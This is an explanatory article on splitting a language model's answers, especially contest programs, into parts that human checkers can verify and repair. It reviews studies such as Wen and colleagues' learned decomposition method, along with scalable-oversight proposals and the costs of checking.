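# Splitting a language model's answer into parts that people can check and repair

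## Why long model answers are hard to check and how splitting is meant to help

In research on supervising AI, decomposition means dividing a language model's answer, or the work of judging it, into parts that a person can handle one at a time. A part may be a function in a program, a step in an argument, a single factual claim or the summary of one passage. Language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, now write programs, analyses and reports that are too long or too hard for one person to check as a whole. Someone who cannot judge a whole answer may still be able to judge its parts, find the faulty one and fix it. Researchers first proposed decomposition for AI in 2018 and have since tried it with human checkers on several kinds of answer, with mixed results.

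For example, a programming contest sets a problem about several piles of stones and a network of roads that connects them all. One move carries one stone along one road. The program must print the fewest moves that make all the piles equal, or −1 if they can't be made equal. A model writes 120 lines of code that pass the sample tests but fail some of the hidden tests, which the contest's software runs without revealing them.

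At this point the checker knows little more than that the program is wrong. The fault could be in the reading of the input, the search for short routes, the arithmetic, or the algorithm's basic approach. To find it, she has to work out the plan from variable names and nested loops and keep it in her head while she reads. Ruling out one stretch of code doesn't help much, since any line may depend on a value set forty lines earlier.

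Now suppose she gets the same program, with the same fault, as six named functions: `read_piles`, `check_zero_piles`, `check_same_piles`, `find_distances`, `calculate_minimum_moves` and `print_answer`. She can see the program's plan from the names. Two of the functions handle special cases, an input with no piles and piles that are already equal, and she may well wonder whether there are others. The program has no function for the case where the stones do not divide evenly among the piles, which makes levelling them impossible. It rounds the average down and carries on, so for piles of 3, 1 and 1 stones it prints 0 when it should print −1. She can repair this by adding one short check, without changing the route-finding code.

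The stone problem is invented, but three of the function names come from *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). In that study, 30 programmers tried to repair contest programs written by GPT-4. People who saw `check_zero_piles` and `check_same_piles` in one of those programs quickly realised that a third boundary condition was missing. With unsplit programs, experts, several of them olympiad medallists, spent at least 68 minutes and repaired 56.7% of the programs; less experienced programmers spent at least 74 minutes and repaired 30%. Both groups repaired more programs, and worked faster, when the programs were split by a model that had learned to do this well.

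### What checking costs

GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models would get most such contest problems right. The difficulty now lies in checking larger pieces of work. Models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures tasks by how long they take people. On its original chart, the length of task that the best models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Models did worse on work that called for judgement. For example, they designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Models' abilities are also getting harder to measure, according to METR's own account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are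 improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026).

Language models are producing more output, and people still need to read it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) offers a simple model of how the human effort a task needs, H, grows with the size of the task, E. If the work is routine and software can check the result, H stays roughly constant. If the work is routine but software cannot check it, H grows as c_v·E, where c_v is the effort of reviewing each unit of output. For novel work that software cannot check, H grows as (ν + c_v)·E, where ν is the novelty of the work. These formulas are assumptions rather than measurements, and *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) gives a reason to doubt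 that effort grows in proportion to task size. The time a check takes depends on how new the contribution is, what evidence exists, what the checker knows and what is at stake, so it can't be predicted from the length of the output. If the model is even roughly right, though, human checking takes about twice as long when the task is twice as long. Splitting is an attempt to reduce c_v.

Where automatic tests exist, they reduce how much people have to check. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) uses the term "verification bottleneck" for the point at which time and attention for checking limit what an organisation can produce, and it treats software engineering as a milder case because tests do much of the checking. In the stone program, however, the hidden tests only show that something is wrong, and a person still has to find the error.

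Surveys suggest that office workers already spend a good part of the time AI saves them on getting usable work out of it, though the figures are rough because they rest on people's own estimates. *Botsitting*, by rawveg, reports on a survey of 6,000 workers in the United States, Britain and Australia by academic researchers and Glean, which sells AI software to companies. The workers estimated that AI saved them 11 hours a week and that they spent 6.4 hours, or 58% of the saving, making it usable. Those 6.4 hours include supplying the model with context, supervising it, debugging and cleaning up, so checking accounts for only some of them. Tech.co's *What Is the AI Rework Tax?* gives a figure of 26% for reviewing and correcting. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* reports that some of the checking falls to other people, often colleagues at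 the same level.

Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, calls the effort of checking AI output the "verification burden", a term she links to a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Information Systems. Her article *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), on the Kansas Press Association's site, explains why checking is hard. People generally know when something they are making is done, but people checking something have no obvious place to stop, because they do not know whether it contains an error, where the error might be or what it would look like. When they do find one, they start another round of correcting and rechecking. Feigh cites a randomised trial from 2025 in which experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI but believed they had been faster. She adds that such studies do not establish a universal "tax" on AI work. The tools used in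 the trial are also now well out of date.

Interviews with people who build software fit her description. One practitioner in *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) checked results "line by line" because, they said, "I'm accountable for it". Hackathon participants in *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) could not reliably judge output in fields they didn't fully understand, and checking was one of the steps they were most likely to skip when time ran short.

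Splitting helps with some of these problems more than others. With a list of six functions, a checker knows where to look and when she has covered the whole list. The list helps much less if she doesn't know enough to judge any of the functions.

### What people split, and what for

The stone program is a finished answer, and splitting it changes its layout but not what it does. Wen and colleagues enforced this by discarding any split program whose output on the test cases differed from the original's. This deliberately keeps the fault in the program so that the checker can find it.

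A person or a model can also split the task before anyone has answered it, by breaking the question into subquestions, getting an answer to each and assembling the results. *Factored Cognition*, a primer by the research organisation Ought, distinguishes systems in which people supervise the steps of reasoning from systems in which they supervise only the final result. Splitting the task produces steps to supervise, but it also adds the work of assembling the answers, which can introduce mistakes of its own.

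People can also divide the work of judging an answer while leaving the answer itself in one piece. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, imagine a model that writes a fantasy novel. Reading every draft in full would take far too much work, so assistant models help by summarising the plot, checking the spelling and grammar, tracing how the characters develop and assessing the flow of the prose. None of these jobs corresponds to a piece of the novel; the plot summary, for example, draws on every chapter.

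A checker's aim matters as much as what she splits. Sometimes she only has to decide whether to accept or reject the answer. She can reject it after finding one definite fault, but to accept it she must have checked everything that matters. Repair requires more, because she has to locate the fault and know what should replace it. For the stone program, the hidden tests have already shown that the answer is wrong, so only the repair remains. A market analysis or a legal memo has no hidden tests, and finding out whether anything is wrong may be most of the work.

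The remaining aim is to produce labels for training, where a model learns from the checker's verdict or the repaired answer. A developer needs a great many labels, so the time spent on each one matters, and the model can learn mistakes that checkers make consistently. This aim is the main reason AI safety researchers took up the subject. They call the wider problem scalable oversight, which means finding methods that let people supervise AI on tasks they could not reliably judge unaided.

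### Where the idea comes from

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification, a method for training models on tasks that no person can perform or judge directly. A human expert receives a question and poses a subquestion, which a copy of the model answers. After several rounds, the expert writes a final answer, and the model learns to produce that answer by itself. The improved model then helps the expert with harder questions, and the cycle repeats. For example, an expert comparing two designs for a city's transit system might ask which is more useful, which costs more and what could go wrong with each, then split the cost question into construction, maintenance and disruption. The experiments used only five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, and a hand-coded algorithm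 replaced the human expert. The model learned almost as quickly as it did when trained on correct answers. But the method for splitting each problem was already coded into the algorithm, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the results did not show whether people can split interesting real problems.

Leike and colleagues applied a similar recursion to judging. In recursive reward modelling, people rate a model's work, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the first model is trained to get high predicted ratings. Once the work gets too hard for people to rate unaided, models from earlier rounds help them, for instance by reviewing whether the experiments in a machine-written research paper were sound. Ought asked whether people who each see very little of a problem could solve it together. In its project *Factored Cognition*, it considered what one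 person with 100 assistants, each with 100 assistants of their own, could and could not do if everyone handled a small and mostly independent task. Ought later tested this with human participants, who evaluated arguments one step at a time.

### The assumption underneath

All of these proposals work only if parts of an answer are easier to judge than the whole, and if verdicts on the parts can be combined into a verdict on the whole.

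The first rests on an older intuition that judging work is easier than doing it. Leike and colleagues explicitly adopt this intuition for many tasks, though not all, and support it with an analogy from computer science. Finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once can take a computer exponentially long with known methods, while checking a proposed trip is quick. They concede that the intuition fails for a bare yes-or-no answer, where checking may mean solving the problem again, but reply that the user can ask for an explanation and judge that. Feigh is less sure. She cites research in which verifying information was no simpler than creating it, and an analysis of 86 studies in which people remembered what they had produced far better than what they had only read. The memory studies suggest that someone reading a model's program starts at a disadvantage that a human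 author would not have had, though they do not show that checking is harder than making.

The round trip also illustrates the other half of the assumption. For a network of 64 points, a checker can easily confirm each of the 64 roads between one stop and the next, but she must also confirm that the trip visits no point twice, and for that she needs the whole list of stops. These verdicts can be combined into a verdict on the whole trip because a mathematician can say exactly which checks are enough. Nobody has a list of sufficient checks for a novel or a transit plan, so Leike and colleagues insist that a split of the judging must cover every aspect, since a model in training may do anything with an aspect that nobody assesses. They suggest having one model propose the split and another point out what it omits.

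How reliably the verdicts on the parts must show that the whole answer is right depends on the aim. For training, Christiano and colleagues consider a small improvement enough. If ten copies of a model working together do 10% better than one copy alone, their joint answers are still worth learning from. Someone deciding whether to accept the stone program needs stronger assurance. If she asks only whether each of the six functions does what its name describes, she could pass all six without noticing the missing check.

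## Deciding where to cut an answer and how small to make the parts

Anyone who splits an answer for checking has to decide what kind of unit to use, whether to split a finished answer or have the model write it in parts, how small to make the parts, how much surrounding material to show with each one, and who or what makes the cuts. These decisions affect one another. For example, making the parts small has little benefit if each one comes with a page of background.

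### Choosing the unit

Programs usually divide into functions, which have definite inputs and outputs. A checker can often run them one at a time. Proofs and data analyses divide into steps, factual reports into claims, and summaries of long documents into passages.

None of these units has a fixed length. If someone cuts the stone program every 20 lines, one cut may well fall inside the loop that searches for routes, leaving two fragments, neither with a job the checker can name. Programming teachers have a better rule, the single responsibility principle, under which each function has one main job. Srinath, Vadaparty and colleagues (2025) describe how they teach it to beginners in *Assessing Problem Decomposition in CS1 for the GenAI Era*. They also warn that very specialised functions may have to pass the same data through several calls, and a reader has to follow every hand-over.

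How prose is divided determines which mistakes a checker can see. If she gets "A because B" as two separate claims, both may look plausible, and she may miss a mistake in the "because". Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) found this problem in medical answers in *MedSNIP*, where a laboratory value means little without its normal range. They keep claims together when the claims form a list that only makes sense as a set, a causal or conditional chain, or a conclusion with its premises. They separate claims when a fact stands on its own, when the topic changes, or when several facts about one subject don't support a single judgement. They also separate a false claim from the true claims around it, since a checker could easily miss it in a larger part.

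### Four tests of a usable split

Whatever the unit, a usable split leaves nothing out and does not change the meaning. The checker can judge each part from what she is shown, and she can see how the parts depend on one another. A single bad split can fail all four tests. Suppose a model's sales report says: "Outside London, sales fell by 4% in the third quarter because the Leeds warehouse shut for six weeks, so they should recover by spring." Someone turns this into three claims:

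- Sales fell by 4% in the third quarter.
- It shut for six weeks.
- Sales should recover by spring.

The claim that the closure caused the fall is missing, so nobody will check it. The 4% figure now seems to cover London as well, which may make a true statement false. The checker can't judge "It shut for six weeks" without knowing what shut. She also can't tell that the forecast of a recovery depends on the warehouse explanation, so if she learns that the explanation is wrong, she won't know to recheck the forecast.

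Software can do some of this testing. For programs, it can compare the outputs before and after the split, as Wen and colleagues do. For prose, Iqbal and colleagues number the sentences of an answer and record which ones each part came from, so they can confirm that every sentence is used in at least one part. The bad split above would pass that check, since all three claims come from the same sentence.

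The four tests compare the split with the answer, so they don't detect anything the task requires but the answer leaves out. The stone program has no function for stones that don't divide evenly, so a perfectly faithful split of it has none either.

### Splitting a finished answer or writing it in parts

People can split a finished answer no matter which model wrote it, and they can compare the result with the original. But a tangled answer may have no good places to cut. If one loop reads the input, searches for routes and counts the moves, nobody can separate those jobs without rewriting the loop, which may change what the program does.

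A model that writes in parts from the start can avoid the tangle, and a checker can stop it at a faulty part before it builds anything on top. *Pomona* (Williams, Evripiotis and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent at Bloomberg that works roughly this way. The agent makes small improvements to existing code and is told to change about ten lines at a time. When a job is bigger, it does one piece and puts the rest on a list. Over three months, one team accepted 32 of its 39 submissions, 28 of them without further changes to the code. Half of the submissions were closed within about two and a quarter hours. Four of the seven rejections were duplicates, because the agent had run again before anyone reviewed its previous submission.

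Most of these jobs were tidying, such as fixing breaches of a coding rule, and this kind of work is easy to divide. A new algorithm is harder to divide. The model has to plan the parts before it writes them, so a mistake in the plan can affect them all, and there is no original answer to test the split against.

Some evidence about early splitting comes from programming students. *Detecting the Reasons for Program Decomposition in CS1 and Evaluating Their Impact* (Charitsis, Piech and Mitchell, 2023) used 49,000 snapshots of code from 168 students on a difficult introductory assignment to identify when they decided to break up their programs. Students who created functions earlier tended to finish sooner and do better in the exam, according to the summary by Srinath and colleagues. Wen and colleagues cite the same study for the claim that poor splits by novices can hinder debugging. That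 would be more relevant to checking, but the study's abstract lists only code complexity, time to a solution and marks as outcomes, and does not mention debugging. The study was also observational, and stronger students may simply plan earlier. It is therefore weak support for the plausible idea that a bad split is worse than none.

### How small to go

Smaller parts are easier to check, but there are more of them, and each has a fixed cost: the checker has to open it, read what it is for and work out where it fits. A simple model, with invented numbers, illustrates the trade-off. Someone splits an answer of L lines into n equal parts. Each part costs h minutes of overhead. Within a part, any line may affect any other, so the checking time grows with the square of the part's length and comes to c·(L/n)². Adding up the n parts gives:

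total time = n·h + c·L²/n

For a program of 120 lines, with h = 2 minutes and c = 0.005, the times are as follows.

| Parts | Lines in each | Overhead (minutes) | Checking (minutes) | Total (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| 6 | 20 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| 24 | 5 | 48 | 3 | 51 |

The total is lowest when n = L·√(c/h), which is six here. The best length for a part is √(h/c), or 20 lines, however long the program is. The exact number of parts doesn't matter much, since four parts and nine parts both take 26 minutes.

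This result depends on checking time growing with the square of a part's length. If every line took the same time to check, however long its part was, splitting would only add overhead. At 0.6 minutes a line, one part would still take 74 minutes, but six would take 84 and twenty-four would take 120. The model also assumes that lines in different parts never affect each other. If the checker also had to spend half a minute on each pair of parts to see whether they fit together, the model's total would be 31.5 minutes for six parts and more than three hours for twenty-four, which make 276 pairs.

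The overhead of checking each part isn't necessarily fixed. In *Chain Reactions*, Cai, Iqbal and Teevan (2016) found that people did simple writing tasks faster when the previous task was of the same type. A checker might therefore save time by taking similar parts one after another.

#### What experiments with people found

*Break It Down* (Cheng, Teevan and colleagues, 2015) compared large and small tasks before language models were in wide use. In the study, 110 online workers each added up a receipt, sorted lines of numbers or transcribed a recording, doing their one kind of task both whole and in pieces. In the whole version of the receipt task, workers added ten prices and entered the total. In the split version, they saw one price at a time and kept a running total.

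Workers made fewer errors with the small tasks in all three cases, and 77% preferred them. But adding and sorting took longer. In the researchers' statistical model, splitting the receipt cut the error rate from about 10% to 5% and raised the time from 55 seconds to 74, though elsewhere the paper gives the increase as 42 seconds. Transcription took no longer in pieces, perhaps because people were already pausing the recording in much the same way. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people had less to remember because they wrote more down, and they doubt that splitting would still help with a task as small as sorting three lines. Their workers were producing answers rather than checking them, and even the unsplit tasks took only a few minutes, so the results are weak evidence about long programs whose parts all depend on each other.

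Di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2018) ran a closer test in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*. They planted three defects in about 100 lines of changes to a computer game and asked 28 developers and students to review the changes. Half the reviewers got all the changes together. The other half got them in two parts, one that reorganised existing code and one that added a new feature. The reviewers who got two parts raised one false alarm in total, compared with six in the other group. They did not find more defects (17 against 20, out of a possible 42 in each group). Their reviews took 13 minutes on average instead of 14, a difference that could easily be chance.

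With the invented numbers above, the model would have predicted 52 minutes for the whole and 29 for the two halves, but the study found no saving close to that. This doesn't refute the square, because reviewers could stop whenever they liked and both groups missed more than half the defects. A complete check might have taken much longer and shown a bigger gap. Splitting may also have added some overhead. Reviewers with two parts took longer on average to get from the first defect to the second, which di Biase and colleagues attributed to closing one set of changes and getting to know another. But only six people in each group found a second defect, and the difference was not statistically significant.

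For prose, smaller parts make checkers more consistent. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) had people judge 120 summaries of stories and medical papers for faithfulness to the source. Some rated each summary as a whole, while others marked each clause as faithful or not, and the researchers averaged the marks. On a 100-point scale, the typical spread between checkers was 14.0 points for whole summaries and 7.8 for clauses. Part of this drop comes from averaging many yes-or-no verdicts, which smooths out individual slips. Checkers who agree can also still all be wrong. The researchers considered splitting summaries further, into single names and numbers, but ruled it out as too expensive.

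Checking a random half of the clauses took less work and ranked the summaries in nearly the same order as checking them all, with a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 means the same order. This is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to accept a particular report, because a mistake may be in the unchecked half.

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, varied the level at which a model's uncertainty appeared. They gave 192 people eight medical questions with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty scores. The others saw a score for the whole answer, for each reasoning step or for each word. In every group, between 62% and 66% of participants' final answers were correct, and the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or time.

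People checked less when they saw the step-by-step version, which showed the model's main claim in a diagram with the arguments for and against it. They opened the links provided on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without scores, and they searched the web less. The clear layout may have made them feel that they had already checked. The scores came from different methods and looked different on screen, so the study can't separate the effect of dividing the answer into steps from the effect of the diagram.

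#### Machine checkers and the limits of counting lines

Researchers have varied the size of parts more directly with machine checkers, which often do worse with the smallest parts. Iqbal and colleagues compared atomic claims with larger groups, typically of two claims. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how well it identified false statements, penalizing both misses and false alarms. GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.32 with atomic claims to 0.43 when people had grouped the claims, and it did about as well when software had grouped them. Some weaker models did worse with the software's groups than with atomic claims. The grouping process also made the wording clearer, but where claims had been merged, clearer wording alone accounted for only about a quarter of the gain.

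*Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that, in the best case, checking every third step of a model's mathematical reasoning gave about 4% higher accuracy than checking every step. The best interval depended on the model that wrote the reasoning and on the computing budget. Checking less often probably helped because a single line of reasoning is often an unfinished thought, so a verdict on it is mostly noise. People may also have trouble judging fragments, though neither study tested people.

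Length is a poor measure of how hard a part is to check. The Bloomberg agent often exceeded its ten-line limit; its median submission changed 37 lines, and the longest changed 168. Nine submissions changed more than 100 lines, yet the team accepted more than half of them within one business day. These submissions usually applied a single rule across a whole file or folder, so a reviewer had only one idea to check. The team has since raised the limit to 100 lines, and Williams and colleagues call for a better way to estimate the effort of a review. The fact-checking system in *ElementCheck* (2026) instead uses structure to decide what to split. It maps how the elements of a sentence connect, checks simple sentences whole and splits only the complicated ones.

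### How much context to show with each part

A checker who sees `calculate_minimum_moves` on its own can't tell whether its input is right. If she sees the other five functions too, she has to read the whole program. She needs something in between, such as a line on what the function is for, a description of its input and output, and an example. For medical claims, Iqbal and colleagues attach a short summary of the topic and the patient.

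Anything on the screen is likely to take up people's time. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which an AI wrote corrections based on reviewers' comments. When reviewers could see these corrections, they spent 5.5% longer looking at the code, and engineers said they felt obliged to check the AI's work as well. The team then hid each correction behind a button, and the slowdown disappeared. The same arrangement would suit a split answer, with the essentials shown next to each part and the rest behind a button.

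Too much background may also put people off reading at all. Srinath and colleagues gave their students multiple-choice questions about how to divide up unfamiliar programs, which needed long descriptions. The teachers suspected that some students had started guessing because one question didn't justify so much reading, so they began asking several questions about each description. A checker could similarly review parts that share the same background in one sitting and read the background only once.

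*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) tested how much source text to retrieve at a time for machine checkers. Passages of fewer than five sentences did poorly, 15 sentences did best, and longer passages did slightly worse. The right amount for a person presumably depends on what they already know.

Krishna and colleagues found that pointing checkers to the relevant place in a source helped only when a summary was mostly correct or stuck closely to the source's wording. An invented claim may have no matching sentence to point to, and then the checker has to search the source herself.

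### Who makes the cut

Cutting by a fixed rule takes the least effort. Software can cut a book after a set number of words, or turn every loop and condition in a program into its own function. The cuts are predictable, but they don't depend on what the text or code is about.

The model that wrote the answer can also split it, but a misreading of the task may carry over into the split. For example, a model that left uneven piles of stones out of its answer is unlikely to give them a heading. A second model may not make the same mistake, though it easily could if the two models had similar training.

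Checkers can make some of the cuts themselves. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people checked news articles based on data, using software that marked claims. The software found 88 claims, and the participants added 73. They dismissed only five of the total. If they had been limited to the software's list, they would have missed nearly half of the claims they chose to look at. More claims also mean more work, but the result is a good argument for letting checkers edit a list of parts.

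Some tools instead choose which parts people should look at. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes a system that picks out regions of large AI-written code changes for review, giving priority to correctness, security and performance over style. This may save a lot of reading, and it suits someone looking for a fault. It is riskier for someone who has to approve the whole change, because she may never look at the regions the model didn't pick.

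People are also poor judges of which split will help them. When Wen and colleagues asked people to judge by intuition which of two splits would make a program easier to repair, the answers were right 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. Researchers therefore have to watch people use the splits to find out which ones help.

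## Teaching a model to make splits that help people

A model can learn little from people's opinions of splits if they can't tell beforehand which split will help them. Wen and colleagues instead timed programmers repairing split programs, and used the records to show GPT-4 what a helpful split looks like. The method needs only a way to score splits, five worked examples and a few prompts, with no retraining.

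### Scoring a split by the repair

Assistive value, or AssistV, is the quality of an answer summed over the time a person spends repairing it:

AssistV = ∫₀ᵀ q(t) dt

Here q(t) is the quality of the answer after t minutes of repair, and T is the length of the session. For contest programs, Wen and colleagues measure quality as the share of test cases that the current version passes. AssistV is the area under the graph of quality against time.

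Suppose a program passes 40% of its tests, and two checkers each have 60 minutes to repair it. The checker with split A makes no progress until minute 30, then raises the pass rate to 70% with one correction and gets no further. The checker with split B reaches 70% at minute 10 and 100% at minute 25.

- Split A: 0.4 × 30 + 0.7 × 30 = 33
- Split B: 0.4 × 10 + 0.7 × 15 + 1.0 × 35 = 49.5

A program that was perfect from the start would score 60. Dividing a score by 60 gives the average pass rate over the hour, which is 55% for A and 82.5% for B. Both splits contain the same program, so each would score 24 without repairs. Repairs added 9 to A's score and 25.5 to B's.

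Recording only whether the repair succeeded would treat a fix at minute 25 the same as one at minute 59, and would give split A nothing. AssistV also counts speed and partial progress, but this can produce odd rankings. Suppose that with split C a checker reaches 90% at minute 20 and never fixes the rest, while with split D she is stuck until minute 30 and then fixes everything. C scores 44 and D scores 42, though anyone who needs a working program would prefer D. A researcher could avoid this by setting q to 1 when the program passes every test and to 0 otherwise. C would then score 0 and D 30.

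The choice of T matters too, since A and B are still tied after ten minutes. Wen and colleagues' instructions let people stop after 30 minutes, but their results include repairs that took more than an hour, so anyone rebuilding the method has to choose T themselves. Computing the score also requires grading every version of the answer. Hidden tests can grade programs with almost no effort, but an expert would have to grade each draft of a market analysis.

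### Collecting repairs and critiques

Wen and colleagues started with programs that a model had written for contest problems. They sampled five splits of each program, with some randomness so that the splits would differ. The splits came from GPT-4, the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, and Code-LLaMA-13B, a small coding model with downloadable weights.

Programmers then repaired the split programs, timed from when they opened the problem. They could run their own inputs through the program and submit new versions to the hidden tests as often as they liked. Afterwards they wrote down which bugs they had fixed, how the split had helped or hindered them (the critique), and what other help they would have wanted.

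Repair time is a noisy measure, because some people are quicker than others and some happen to look in the right place first. Nobody debugged the same problem twice, since the second attempt would have been easier, so two splits of one program went to different people. A difference in AssistV could therefore come from the people rather than the splits. To reduce this risk, Wen and colleagues paired two splits of a program only if the scores differed substantially and the critiques agreed on the reason, so that the strengths people saw in the better split matched the weaknesses they saw in the worse one.

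They matched the critiques by hand and kept five pairs. Five were enough for in-context learning, which means putting examples in a model's prompt instead of retraining it. They also had GPT-3.5-turbo judge whether the critiques matched in 50 test pairs, and it agreed with the manual verdict every time. Matching would therefore be easy to automate for a larger collection, but the hours of repair would not be.

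One of the five pairs comes from a problem about two pirates and a row of numbered chests. In each move, a pirate picks a number x for which chest 2x + 1 exists, then takes one coin from each of chests x, 2x and 2x + 1. The program must print the fewest moves that empty every chest, or −1 if that is impossible. The model's program recognises the impossible cases but counts the moves wrongly. For three chests holding 1, 2 and 3 coins, it prints 1 when the answer is 3.

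The worse split of this program has four functions besides the main routine. `is_valid_input` checks that the number of chests is odd, `initialize_chests` pads the list with zeros, `make_move` takes coins out of chests, and `calculate_minimum_moves` does everything else, including testing for the special case of a single chest. The better split has only three: `read_input`, `check_validity` and `calculate_minimum_moves`.

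According to the critique, the worse split follows the syntax of the code rather than the logic of the problem. Padding a list is not a step in reasoning about the pirate problem, and one of the two special cases is inside the main calculation. The better split puts both special cases in `check_validity`. People could quickly see that this function was correct, so the fault had to be in `calculate_minimum_moves`. The better split also has fewer parts and keeps the whole faulty loop in one part.

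### Critique, refine and rank

The method uses GPT-4 for three jobs, each with its own prompt.

| Job | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | The problem and a split program | A critique of the split |
| Refiner | The problem, a split program and a critique of it | A revised split |
| Ranker | The problem and two split programs | The split that will help people more |

Wen and colleagues build the examples for all three prompts from the same five pairs. The critic's examples show the worse split, then the critique. The refiner's examples show the worse split and the critique, then the better split. The ranker's examples show both splits, then the correct choice and the reasons for it.

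A new program then goes through these steps:

1. GPT-4 writes a program for the problem.
2. GPT-4 splits it into functions in response to a plain prompt.
3. The critic explains how the split could help people more.
4. The refiner revises the split, with an instruction to change nothing that the critique doesn't mention.
5. The ranker chooses among several revised splits produced in this way.

The ranker compares two splits at a time, so anyone rebuilding the method needs a rule for choosing among more than two, such as a knockout tournament. People can also edit the critic's critique, for example to ask for a finer split of one difficult function.

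The critic comments only on how the program is divided. Models can also criticise the answer itself, but that requires finding the fault, which GPT-4 did badly on these programs. A good split can help even when no model can identify what is wrong.

If the output check finds a difference between a split program and the original, the model tries again, up to eight times. If it still fails, the checker gets the original program. With a few examples in the prompt, GPT-4 produced matching splits 98.8% of the time and Code-LLaMA-13B 92.9%. The split program must reproduce even the original's wrong outputs exactly, because otherwise a split that happened to fix the bug would get a high AssistV for the wrong reason. The check covers only the inputs in the test cases, so a split could still change what the program does on other inputs.

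### Two simpler ways to split

Wen and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones, and applied the same output check to both.

One of them aims to reduce cyclomatic complexity, a measure that Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976. It is roughly the number of points where a program can branch, plus one. To lower it, every if-statement and loop becomes a separate function, and GPT-4 then adds a description of each function.

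The other simple method is a plain prompt that gives GPT-4 a few examples of split programs, written by the researchers, and an instruction to divide the program into functions that handle specific tasks. The full method starts from this kind of split, so any advantage over the plain prompt comes from critiquing, refining and ranking.

The table below compares the versions on problems from Code-Contests, one of the two collections in the study. The last column gives the complexity of each program's most complex function, averaged over programs.

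| Version | Functions per program | Average complexity | Highest complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsplit | 0.4 | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Complexity rule | 5.2 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| Plain prompt | 2.9 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Learned from repairs | 4.3 | 2.2 | 3.7 |

The complexity rule made the best splits by these measures, but people did better with the learned splits and rated them much more helpful. The pirate program illustrates a possible reason: a rule based only on syntax treats a special case and an inner step of a calculation the same way, although a checker can rule out the special case at a glance and may need to see the inner step in its loop.

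### Predicting which split will help

To test the ranker, Wen and colleagues took pairs of splits whose AssistV they had already measured and tried several ways of predicting which split was better. The human prediction was the majority vote of three programmers, who looked at each pair without repairing either program.

| Method of prediction | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Programmers' intuition | 49.5 |
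| Lower cyclomatic complexity | 48.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, no examples | 54.3 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, with examples | 62.5 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 66.7 |
| GPT-4, with examples (the ranker) | 78.1 |

Wen and colleagues conclude that models can learn to be better than people at predicting what helps people. The comparison slightly favours the ranker, since its prompt contained measured examples while the programmers relied on intuition. The programmers might have improved after studying the same five pairs, though GPT-4 also beat them by 17 points without any examples. The ranker still chose the wrong split more than a fifth of the time.

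These errors matter because Wen and colleagues also used the ranker to test whether the critic was necessary. They removed the critic and had GPT-4 write the revised splits directly. The ranker ranked the splits made with the critic higher in 58.8% of comparisons and those made without it higher in 35.3%. This is weak evidence for the critic, because nobody repaired programs for this test and the ranker learned from the same five critiques as the critic. The ranker may therefore favour any split that follows the advice in those critiques, whether or not the split helps people.

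### A smaller model and a shortcut

The full method calls GPT-4 several times for each program, which costs money, and other researchers can't reproduce the results if OpenAI changes or withdraws the model. Wen and colleagues therefore distilled the method into Code-LLaMA-13B, meaning that they trained the small model to imitate the large one's output. They ran the full method on many programs and kept the problem P, the original program A and the final split S for each. Training then minimised the standard loss

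L = −Σₜ log π(Sₜ | S₍₁…ₜ₋₁₎, A, P)

where π is the probability that the small model gives to the next fragment of the split, Sₜ, after seeing the fragments before it. The trained model goes from program to split in one step, with no critique or ranking.

The ranker rated the small model's splits much better than those of the untrained Code-LLaMA and somewhat better than GPT-4's plain splits. This result has the same weakness as the test of the critic. In a second test, which didn't depend on the ranker, other models judged and repaired programs more accurately with the small model's splits than with GPT-4's plain ones. It is still unknown whether people would benefit as much.

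A more obvious shortcut is to ask for a split program in the first place. When Wen and colleagues tried this with GPT-4, strict accuracy (the share of programs that pass every test) fell from 18.3% to 16.7%, and the average share of tests passed fell from 41.5% to 37.4%. Wen and colleagues suggest this happened because most of the code GPT-4 had learned from was not well divided. But the drop in strict accuracy is tiny, from 22 correct programs to 20 on the study's 120 problems from the APPS collection, and newer models may not lose any accuracy. The better reason for splitting afterwards is that people then repair the same program in every condition of the experiment, so only the split differs.

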